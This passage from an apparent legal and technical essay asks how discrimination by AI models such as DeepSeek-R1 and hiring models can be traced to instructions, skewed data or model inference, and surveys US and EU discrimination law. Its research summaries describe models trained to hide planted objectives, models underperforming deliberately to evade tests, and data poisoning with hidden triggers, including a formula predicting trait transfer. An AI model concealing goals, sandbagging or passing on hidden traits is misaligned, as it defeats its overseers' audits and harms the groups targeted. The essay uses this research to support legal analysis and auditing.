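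Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models and matched them to web documents about villains and domination. But they had to search a public collection because the models' training data are secret, and a match does not show that a document created the feature. When they fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of the human-written documents, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. When they used machine-written questions and answers based on the same documents, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned and few were incoherent.

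Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They found that a fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers the more closely a question resembled the fine-tuning data, as measured by the original model's activations. The correlation between distance from that data and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment although the content stayed the same. If they are right and political training did weaken R1's code, the flaws should be worst when a coding request reads most like a political question, which anyone with R1's weights could test.

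Emergent misalignment makes model inference a plausible cause of discrimination, because it shows that narrow training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody requested and that isn't obviously connected to the training material. It supports CrowdStrike's explanation of R1 less strongly. CrowdStrike suggests that political training led to insecure code, but in these experiments training on insecure code led to bad conduct in general, and the harm wasn't confined to particular groups.

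Training data also cannot always show whether a developer intended a behaviour. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, DeepSeek ordered the political training but not the insecure code that resulted as a side effect. A developer that knew of the research could order the same training in the hope of causing that side effect, and its training data would look the same. Internal test results would be better evidence because they could show what the developer knew.

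The order may not even leave bad examples in the training data. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. Their grader rewarded inaccurate answers. An examiner would then find the order in the grading instructions.

### Harmful traits in clean-looking data

A careful reader could recognise the data that lead to emergent misalignment as bad, but not the data in **subliminal learning**. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats.

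The teacher and student must start from the same model. It is less clear whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also produced the effect by training all of a small model's weights, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

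Suppose a supplier uses a model that is biased against a religious group to write mathematics exercises, and sells them to a developer whose model has the same origin. The developer's model might acquire the bias even if no exercise mentions religion, so a review that finds nothing wrong with the exercises doesn't rule out the supplier as the source. Clarke and colleagues transmitted general misalignment through lists of numbers, though the experiments don't show that prejudice against a protected group passes on this way.

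An examiner should ask which model wrote the training data, because a model is unlikely to acquire bias from data that doesn't visibly show it if an unrelated model wrote that data. For example, DeepSeek trained a Llama model on answers from R1, which has a different origin. If that Llama model acquired its bias from those answers, the cause is more likely to be something visible in them.

Clarke and colleagues also showed that testing a supplier's data separately can miss a behaviour that appears when the data is mixed with other data. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt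 mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

They suggest that the 5,000 lists leave it unclear whether German goes with the name or with the number task, because the two always occur together. The model links German mainly to the task, so it doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The added lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple statistical model predicts how much of the trait appears:

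L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the tendency to stay close to the original model. With the paper's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. The formula reproduces the general pattern but doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work alone.

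Replacing Michael with the name of an ethnic group, and German with bad code, would produce a result much like the one CrowdStrike reported. Retraining without the poisoned lists would remove the behaviour, but so would retraining without the clean ones. An expert who ran only one of these experiments could blame an innocent supplier. So far the evidence comes mostly from two small language models and data that researchers designed for the purpose.

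### Searching for a planted objective

Several experiments have measured how often investigators find a behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. In the best known, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that grade models and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. In a later exercise, investigators with only outside access also failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

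In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the search thousands of times. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had the model continue many varied texts outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that did not. The agent had no access to the training data, which may be why examining internals helped less than the human teams' experience would suggest.

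The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% with the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and 22.2% with models that had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training in concealment.

In one planted behaviour that resembled discrimination, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it. Having a model write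 the user's side could therefore suggest which groups to include in a counterfactual test.

These success rates are probably too optimistic for a real dispute. The agent had ten guesses and succeeded if any one was correct. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often an investigator would accuse an innocent developer. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals, while a bias from bulk training may be spread much more widely. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that nobody planted anything, and even weaker evidence that the model has no natural bias.

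### What attribution can establish about a frontier model

For the most advanced models, attribution depends mainly on the developer's cooperation. With the checkpoints and training records, an examiner can often find the training stage where a gap appeared. If that stage was post-training, the developer can repeat it without a particular set of examples or grading rule and see whether the gap disappears. For R1, DeepSeek could repeat the post-training from its base model several times with the political material and several times without it, then run CrowdStrike's tasks on every version. If only the versions trained on the political material wrote worse code for Tibetan and Uyghur customers, that would be strong evidence that the material contributed to it.

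Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't have DeepSeek's post-training data. Because R1's weights are published, they can compare it with its base model or look for political features inside it. With a closed model, they could only test its behaviour. Nobody can yet reliably trace a diffuse bias in a frontier model to particular documents among trillions of words, or rule out a dataset as the cause by reading it. Even if DeepSeek ran the experiment successfully, the result would not show whether anyone at the company had wanted Uyghur customers to get worse code.

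## Proving intentional discrimination without a known instruction

A US disparate treatment claim depends on the defendant's intent, and few defendants admit that they meant to discriminate. Courts therefore let claimants prove intent with circumstantial evidence. Courts developed these methods for human managers and officials, who know their own reasons and may lie about them. But a company whose model treats a group worse may be telling the truth when it says that it gave no instruction to discriminate and doesn't know the reason.

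### Testing the company's explanation

The best-known method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts also use it for claims about age, disability, housing and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026). It has three steps:

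1. The claimant presents enough evidence to support an inference of discrimination, known as a prima facie case. Usually she shows that she has a protected trait, that she was qualified, that the employer rejected or otherwise disadvantaged her, and that someone without the trait fared better.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason.
3. The claimant tries to show that this reason is a pretext, either because discrimination is the likelier motive or because the explanation isn't believable.

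The employer must state a reason at step 2 but doesn't have to prove it. The claimant bears the burden of proving intent throughout, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). The claimant in that case was a heterosexual woman who had lost a promotion and then her post to gay colleagues, and the Court rejected a rule that required extra evidence from members of majority groups. This ruling on evidence matters for AI because the hiring models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

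An applicant can often complete step 1 against an employer that uses an AI tool, because she doesn't need to know how the tool works. At step 2, the employer might say that the model gave her a low score. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) that the employer's reason must be clear and reasonably specific, so a score alone may not be enough.

Step 3 is harder. A false reason suggests that the employer is hiding the real one. But if the hiring manager sincerely believed that the score measured skill, the explanation was an honest mistake, which many US courts do not treat as a pretext. A counterfactual test could show that the score depended on race, but not that the manager knew this. The method works better when a company's account conflicts with its own records, for example if a developer denies changing how its model treats a group but its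 change log shows a new filter on the group's name.

Some judges want to abandon the framework. In *Ames*, Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that it has no basis in the text of Title VII and that lower courts are free to proceed without it. The Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* describes another challenge the Court declined to hear. In August 2026, a former P&G employee asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to drop the framework. The court refused, but two of the three judges said they would welcome a future case designed to end its use, as The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026) reported.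 Without the framework, a claimant would still have to prove intent, but a court could weigh test results and company records together without first asking whether the stated reason was false.

Title VII would not cover DeepSeek-R1's users because they were customers, not job applicants. A US customer might instead sue under section 1981, a civil rights statute on making and enforcing contracts, which covers race and ethnicity but not religion. Judge Duncan (2026) applied that limit in *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation*, where a car-repair chain had refused a franchise to a Jewish man. The court found that the discrimination was religious because the chain accepted only Christians, including some ethnic Jews. A Uyghur business could therefore try a section 1981 claim, while a Falun Gong group probably could not. The developer might reply that its model reacted to Islam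 and not to Uyghur ethnicity. An internal test that separated the effects of religion and ethnicity could then decide the claim.

### Inferring purpose from events

Another method comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which a Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for affordable housing. The Supreme Court found no proof of a racial purpose but listed evidence that could reveal one. Courts use the list mainly when a government policy looks neutral and claimants say it had a discriminatory purpose. Most of the items have an equivalent in the records of a model:

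| Evidence | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| The effect on the group | Counterfactual tests and records of real decisions |
| Historical background | Earlier versions that treated the group worse, or earlier orders to censor it |
| Events leading up to the decision | A change of prompt, data or training shortly before the gap appeared |
| Departures from normal procedure | A release without the company's usual bias tests, or an unlogged change |
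| Departures from normal priorities | Acceptance of a flaw rate the company would usually fix |
| Statements by decision-makers | Internal messages and instructions to raters |

A very stark effect can sometimes be almost enough on its own to prove purpose. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco officials had refused laundry permits to about 200 Chinese applicants and granted them to nearly all the others, about 80 people. The Court could find no explanation except hostility. An equally stark pattern in a model's output is weaker evidence of a human purpose, because skewed data or the model's own generalisation could also produce it. If a company denies giving an instruction, the claimant will therefore depend more on the other items, and the company holds most of that evidence.

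Knowing that a policy will harm a group is also not enough to prove discriminatory intent. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) concerned a state law that gave veterans preference for government jobs when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The legislators must have known that the law would disadvantage women, but the Court upheld it because a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

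This test could give different results for R1's refusals and its insecure code. If DeepSeek's instructions to the model named Falun Gong as a subject to avoid, the company chose the refusals because of the group. If the insecure code was a side effect of political training, DeepSeek at most accepted it in spite of the harm, and may not have known about it.

An employer can also be liable for intentional discrimination when the person who made the decision had no discriminatory motive. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to a technician's service in the army reserve made reports against him, and a personnel manager who did not share their hostility relied on those reports when she fired him. The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of such hostility, does something intended to get an employee fired or otherwise penalized, and that act is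 a proximate cause of the penalty, meaning that the link between them is reasonably direct. An independent review by the manager does not automatically break the link.

A prejudiced employee who wrote training examples to make a model reject Muslims could fit this pattern, even if the executives who released the model did not know about the examples. But the claimant would have to identify the employee's purpose and trace the rejections to those examples. *Staub* also left open whether the rule covers co-workers, who have less authority than supervisors, and many people who rate a model's answers work for outside contractors. If no person involved was biased, *Staub* does not help the claimant unless a court accepts the model's use of a trait in place of a supervisor's hostility.

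### Whether intent has to be a person's

One position is that only a human purpose counts:

1. Disparate treatment requires the defendant to discriminate intentionally.
2. A model has no intentions of the kind the law requires.
3. A company intends only what the people who act for it intend.
4. None of those people wanted the group to be treated worse.

It follows that the company did not discriminate intentionally, however the model behaved. The third premise is open to some doubt. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency* that in a 1987 criminal case against the Bank of New England, an appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew and treat it as the bank's knowledge. But purposes are harder to combine than knowledge. If one engineer selects the data, another trains the model and a third releases it, all for innocent reasons, those reasons do not add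 up to a hostile one. The fourth premise is a factual claim, and a company's denial is not enough to establish it.

A more practical objection is that companies could escape liability by handing decisions to software. The judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about AI hiring tools, warned that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", but she was deciding whether a software vendor could be sued for disparate impact, not what counts as intent. Nor would this gap in liability make any of the premises false. Where a statute allows disparate impact claims, the victim can sue without proving intent. Section 1981 does not allow such claims, so a Uyghur customer could be left without a discrimination claim under that law.

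On a rival view, a model that uses a protected trait is itself a rule that classifies people by that trait:

1. A rule that openly treats people differently by a protected trait is disparate treatment, even if its authors meant no harm.
2. The model is the rule by which the company makes its decisions.
3. Changing only the trait changes the model's decisions.

Using the model would then be disparate treatment whether the trait played its role because of an order, skewed data or the model's own inference. The first premise has strong support. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court found disparate treatment even though the employer had an actuarial reason and no apparent hostility. Evidence from inside the model can support the third premise. So can counterfactual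 tests, which resemble the Court's question in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) of whether the employer would have made a different choice if the employee's sex had been different.

The second premise is the weakest, because a company may not know what its model's weights contain. Suppose an employer bought a sealed rulebook and applied it without reading it, and one rule deducted points from women. Supporters of this view would say that the employer meant to apply the rules and that this is enough. Opponents would say that it never meant to use sex. *Manhart* doesn't settle the question, because the employer in that case wrote its rule and knew that it used sex.

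Proving that a model uses a trait also may not prove that a particular person lost the job because of it. Suppose a model accepts 62% of Black applicants and 50% of otherwise identical white ones, which matches the largest gap Karvonen and Marks found. It rejects 50 of every 100 white applicants, and would have accepted 12 of those 50 under a Black name (assuming that such a name never hurts). The chance that race caused a particular white applicant's rejection is therefore 24%, well short of "more likely than not". Rerunning that person's own application many times under both kinds of name would give a better estimate. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed a claimant to win if the trait was a motivating factor in the decision, though this can limit the remedy. Section 1981 requires proof that the result would have been different without the trait.

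The remaining position relies on what the company learns after release:

1. The company learns from a reliable test that its model gives a group worse results.
2. It keeps selling the model, although it could repair or withdraw it.
3. Someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain intends that result.

The company would then intend the harm from the date it learned of it. Criminal and tort law often use the third premise, but *Feeney* is a serious obstacle to using it in discrimination cases, because the Massachusetts legislators also knew what would happen. The Court said that an inevitable harm can support a strong inference of purpose, but that an inference is not proof. A company might also have another reason for leaving its model alone. For example, removing race and gender from Gemma-3 12B's decisions also lowered its general knowledge score. If a cheap repair works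 without such drawbacks, the company's refusal to use it is harder to explain innocently.

A weaker version is that the law should treat the company as if it intended the harm. The Supreme Court set some precedent for this in *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), when it held that a school receiving federal money can be liable for sex discrimination if it is deliberately indifferent to known and severe harassment among its pupils. But that rule depends on the conditions attached to federal funding and on the school's control over pupils, so a court could not simply apply it to a software company.

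The last two positions make a better argument together than either does alone. A company that knows its model responds to ethnicity itself, and keeps using it, is knowingly applying an ethnic classification. Its knowledge answers the objection about the sealed rulebook. *Feeney* is less relevant to such a classification because it concerned a preference for veterans, which the Court treated as neutral between the sexes. Where nobody can prove an instruction, this argument is probably a US claimant's best route to intent, although there appears to be no Supreme Court ruling on it. A claimant can help establish knowledge by sending the company a well-documented test and keeping proof of the date, but the argument covers only harm done afterwards.

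The argument is stronger for R1's refusals than for its insecure code. CrowdStrike's published figures for Tibet may be due to chance, so DeepSeek could deny that they gave it reliable knowledge. DeepSeek also can't withdraw weights that others have already downloaded, though it could stop offering the model on its own service, warn users or publish a repaired version.

### Proposals to judge the design instead

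In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) accept that present AI systems do not have intentions as people do, but argue that their makers should still be liable. They propose objective standards, under which courts judge a company by how much risk it created and what it did to reduce it. In copyright, for instance, a court would consider whether the AI company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, instead of examining every infringing output separately. If the company had, its practices would count as fair use.

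Discrimination law could adopt a similar test. A court would ask whether a developer had tested its model on the groups likely to be affected, compared the results with a proper baseline and repaired the gaps it found. The court would not need to know whether an instruction, skewed data or the model's own inference caused the discrimination. But a judge could not substitute this test for intent under Title VII's ban on disparate treatment. A legislature would have to change the statute, or the claimant would have to bring another claim, such as negligence. A safe harbour for companies that make enough effort would also leave some victims without compensation, including people harmed by a bias that good tests had missed.

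In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would keep intent but widen its meaning. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. This would challenge the view that only human purposes count. However, their evidence concerns AI agents that persist in goals and form strategies, and a model that rates one name slightly lower than another may show no sign of pursuing a goal.

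Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" is closer to existing law, because it treats a system's design as evidence about the people who made it. They propose examining three things:

- The system's goals, as evidence of intent. These include the reward used in training, the quantity the system is built to maximise and the examples used to fine-tune it.
- Its ability to predict outcomes, as evidence of what its makers could foresee. Risk scores and logged warnings would count.
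- Its safeguards, as evidence of care. A court would compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent.

The results go into a diagram with a point for each company, person and AI system, although the AI system is never liable. Lines between the points represent decisions, such as designing a screening tool or choosing to use it, and a court weights each line according to the evidence.

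If DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for writing insecure code for Uyghurs, the reward would be close to direct proof of intent. A reward for political conformity would prove that DeepSeek intended to censor, but it would be much weaker evidence that it intended the insecure code. Emergent misalignment is a problem for this proposal because a model can acquire harmful behaviour that differs from anything its training rewarded. In that case, the training design would show the developer's aims but would not explain the model's behaviour.

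The proposal may also attribute too much knowledge to developers. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law should treat developers as knowing about any risk that appears in their training data. A large language model's training data may describe almost every known risk, so a court that applied this rule literally would assume that every developer knew about all of them. Test results that reached a developer's staff are much better evidence of knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang's two discrimination examples, on tenant screening and hiring, are disparate impact cases, so they don't show that a court would accept a system's goals as proof of disparate treatment.

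### Direct discrimination in the EU

EU law makes much of this argument unnecessary. Under the 2000 Race Equality Directive, direct discrimination occurs when someone is treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. The claimant does not have to prove hostility. In *Dekker* (1990), a case about an employer that refused to hire a pregnant woman, the EU's Court of Justice held that liability does not depend on fault.

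The trait must still be the ground for the treatment. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters at a height of at least six metres in a mainly Roma district and about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. A counterfactual test is a good way to answer a similar question about a model. If only the word "Uyghur" changes and the code gets worse, that is good evidence that ethnicity was the ground, whichever of the three causes produced the result. If the model reacts to something merely associated with the group, such as an address, the claim may be for indirect discrimination, which the company can try to justify.

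The main limit is that the EU's general ban on religious discrimination covers only employment and related areas, while the Race Equality Directive applies to goods and services offered to the public. As under section 1981, a Uyghur customer would be better placed than a Falun Gong customer, who would have to rely on national law.

### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear a case that could change how claimants prove the purpose of a neutral-looking policy. It concerns four selective middle-school programmes in Montgomery County, Maryland. In 2017, after a consultant reported racial disparities in admissions, the school district began comparing applicants with pupils from schools with similar poverty levels, and considering whether an applicant had able classmates at the local school. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, by the parents' lawyers Roper,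 Kieser and colleagues (2026), reports that Asian American pupils' share of invitations to one of the programmes fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

During the pandemic, the district switched to a lottery for pupils who scored well enough compared with others from similar schools. The lawyers say that, on a common scale, pupils from the least poor schools needed a maths score at the 93rd percentile to enter the science lottery, while those from the poorest schools needed the 60th. Asian American pupils are concentrated in the least poor schools. The parents argue that the district chose these neutral-looking criteria to admit fewer Asian American pupils.

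In *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit. It followed *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), Judge King's ruling about a Virginia high school, which requires claimants to show that the group's share of admissions is lower than its share of applicants. The claimants did not show this for Asian American pupils, so the court did not consider the evidence of intent. Roper and colleagues say that the First Circuit takes the same approach, while the Second and Third Circuits allow claimants to prove intent without showing this disparity.

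The district's lawyers, Barley, Sagar and McKay (2026), in *Brief in Opposition*, deny that the appeals courts disagree, and say that all of them require some disproportionate harm. They also say that the lottery replaced an in-person test that the pandemic had made impractical, and that the trial judge found no plausible claim of a racial purpose. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the Fourth Circuit's rule would permit deliberate discrimination as long as the group still did at least as well as its share of applicants. (His wife was one of the lawyers for the parents in the Virginia case.)

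The parents asked whether claimants must show any disparate impact before a court considers evidence of intent. The Court accepted a narrower question, whether claimants must show harm to the group as a whole relative to its share of applicants. The Court could therefore reject this benchmark and still require proof of some other harm.

Suppose a city uses an AI model to choose apprentices. One ethnic group makes up 20% of applicants and used to receive 40% of places. Officials write in emails that they want fewer of its members, and a contractor adjusts how much weight the model gives to neighbourhood until the group receives 25%. If the Court upholds the Fourth Circuit's rule, the claim fails despite the emails, because 25% is more than 20%. The claimants' best response would be to prove that the model uses ethnicity itself, since the rule applies to neutral policies and not to those that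 openly classify people. They would then have more need of the argument that a model can be a classifying rule.

If the Court rejects the benchmark, a judge could consider the emails together with the fall from 40% to 25%. Old versions of the model and records of its earlier decisions would become important evidence because they would show what had changed. But the ruling would do little to help claimants who have no emails or similar evidence. They would still need proof of purpose, and would still have to rule out skewed data and model inference as explanations.

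The Equal Protection Clause binds public bodies, so the decision would not directly govern a private developer or employer. However, courts also use the *Arlington Heights* factors under some civil rights statutes, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reported that the case could affect employment law. Proof of intent is also becoming more important because the Trump administration has been trying to end disparate impact, including through a June 2026 Justice Department opinion. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reported that the Court would hear arguments in the coming months. Until the Court rules, the Fourth Circuit's benchmark binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

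## Disparate impact claims, which do not require the cause

A claimant who can't prove intent may still have a disparate impact claim, which concerns a practice's effect on a group rather than the reason anyone adopted it. In principle, it doesn't matter whether someone ordered the model to treat the group worse, the training data were skewed or the model generalised on its own. Some questions about cause still come up during the case, and US law allows the claim only in certain settings.

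### From *Griggs* to the 1991 Act

The Supreme Court first recognised the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, and both excluded more Black people than white people. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Court held that the requirements violated Title VII because neither was significantly related to success in the job.

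*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made the claim harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in the other jobs were white. The Court held that this comparison wasn't enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice responsible. It also left them with the burden of proof on whether the practice was justified. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved that burden to the employer but kept the requirement to identify a practice. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the resulting steps:

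1. The claimant identifies a particular practice of the employer's and proves that it disproportionately harms a group defined by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer proves that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

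The employer has to do more here than in a disparate treatment case, where it only has to state a reason. But a successful claimant gets less, because Title VII allows back pay and orders to change the practice, while it allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. A claimant who has some evidence of an instruction therefore has good reason to bring both claims.

### How far the cause still matters

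The claimant has to prove which practice caused the disparity, but not what made the practice work that way. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job. A model passes 500 of the men and 400 of the women to a recruiter, who hires one in ten of each group, or 50 men and 40 women. Records of each stage would show that the disparity arose at the model, so the claimant could complete step 1 without knowing anything about the model's training.

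If the recruiter had hired 50 of the 400 women, the final numbers would be equal, but the women the model rejected could still sue. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a fair overall result does not excuse a test that excludes one group disproportionately.

The phrase "robust causality" comes from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas non-profit alleged that a state agency gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but that an imbalance alone is not enough, so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create. In a hiring case, the employer could reply that the model accepted fewer women because the women who applied had less experience. A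 counterfactual test is a good answer to this because it compares applications that differ only in the applicant's gender.

A company also should not be able to defeat the claim by arguing that its model only repeats inequality already present in the training data. Duke Power hadn't created the segregated schools that left many Black applicants without diplomas, but it was still liable for excluding them from jobs by requiring diplomas. Duke Power would have won *Griggs* if robust causality required the employer to have created the underlying difference.

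At the justification step, an employer can sometimes defend a model that it can't explain. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines describe three ways to validate a selection method:

- **Criterion-related validity** means that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of job performance.
- **Content validity** means that the test resembles the work itself.
- **Construct validity** means that the test measures a trait that matters for the job.

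The criterion-related method suits an opaque model best, because the employer only has to compare the model's scores with how people later performed. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that an employer has to explain why its model uses particular features with particular weights, and that a company that can't explain its own model has an even heavier burden. That overstates the employer's burden if strong performance data are enough. But performance data can also be skewed. If biased managers rated women lower, a model that learned their bias will look accurate when the employer checks it against their ratings. The claimant may then need to investigate the training data after all.

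The claimant can often propose an alternative without knowing the cause. For example, Karvonen and Marks's edit nearly closed Mistral Small 24B's race and gender gaps while barely lowering its general knowledge score. Gemma-3 12B's score fell further, so an employer could argue that the edited version was not equally effective, although that score is a poor measure of how well a model picks employees. An employer that uses a closed model can't edit its weights, so the claimant would do better to propose a different model, a changed prompt or a lower cut-off score.

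### Whether an opaque model fits the exception

The 1991 Act makes an exception to the rule on particular practices if the claimant shows that the elements of an employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis". The court may then treat the whole process as one practice. The memorandum that Congress designated as the Act's legislative history on this point gives the example of *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a challenge to Alabama's minimum heights and weights for prison guards. The two minimums were parts of a single measure of strength, so a woman challenging them would not have to separate their effects.

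A claimant challenging a large model may not need the exception, although it seems to fit, because nobody can say what each of the model's billions of weights contributes to a rejection. Kim and Eisler argue that an algorithm is itself a particular employment practice. They contrast it with *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), in which about 1.5 million women could not sue together because thousands of managers had made pay and promotion decisions in their own ways. *Griggs* supports this view, since the Court judged the intelligence test as a whole and nobody had to show which questions excluded Black applicants.

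Their argument is weaker if employers use the same model in different ways. Karvonen and Marks's hiring models showed large gaps only with realistic prompts, so two employers that use the same weights with different prompts may have different practices, and a test of one may prove little about the other. The claimant should define the practice as the model together with the prompt and settings the employer used.

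The exception matters more for the parts of a hiring system that surround the model. A system may include a program that reads résumés, a model that scores them, a cut-off and a recruiter. The scores and the cut-off are much like Alabama's height and weight rules. If women score five points lower on average but the employer interviews everyone, no woman loses an interview. The same cut-off would also do no harm if women and men scored equally, so it makes sense to treat the scores and the cut-off as one practice. But records of who passed the model and whom the recruiter then chose would separate the recruiter's decisions from the scoring.

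It is less clear whether the exception applies when the elements could be separated, but only with records that the claimant doesn't have. The employer would argue that they can be separated, and the statute puts the burden of proving otherwise on the claimant. So a claimant should ask for stage-by-stage records before relying on the exception, and have an expert explain why any analysis of the separate parts would fail. Interpretability could make the exception harder to use, because if an expert can remove the effect of employment gaps from a model's scores, the employer may argue that using those gaps is a separate practice that the claimant must prove harmful on its own.

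The exception also doesn't apply to age claims, because Congress did not add it to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court applied the *Wards Cove* rule to that statute. The police officers lost because they had shown only that a pay plan was less generous to older officers, without identifying a specific practice within it that caused the difference. The employer's defence is also easier, since it only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

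### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on AI hiring tools has reached its present stage without anyone establishing why the tools might discriminate. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which he cites as a sign that no person read his application.

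Mobley sued Workday in 2023 under Title VII, section 1981, the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, and California law, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC, which enforces the federal employment discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting him. After two rounds of motions to dismiss, only disparate impact claims about race, age and disability remained, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The section 1981 claim, which requires intent, was no longer in the case.

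Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer, so Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether the statutes covered it. In July 2024 she rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent of the employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday's customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates.

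In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action, a single lawsuit that people with similar claims can choose to join, for applicants aged 40 and over. Kim and Eisler note that Lin described Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applied to all these applicants. This is a good sign for claimants who have to identify a particular practice, especially in age claims, which lack the non-separability exception. But Workday can ask Lin to reconsider the collective once there is more evidence. If that evidence shows that employers configured the tools very differently, the policy may turn out to be less unified.

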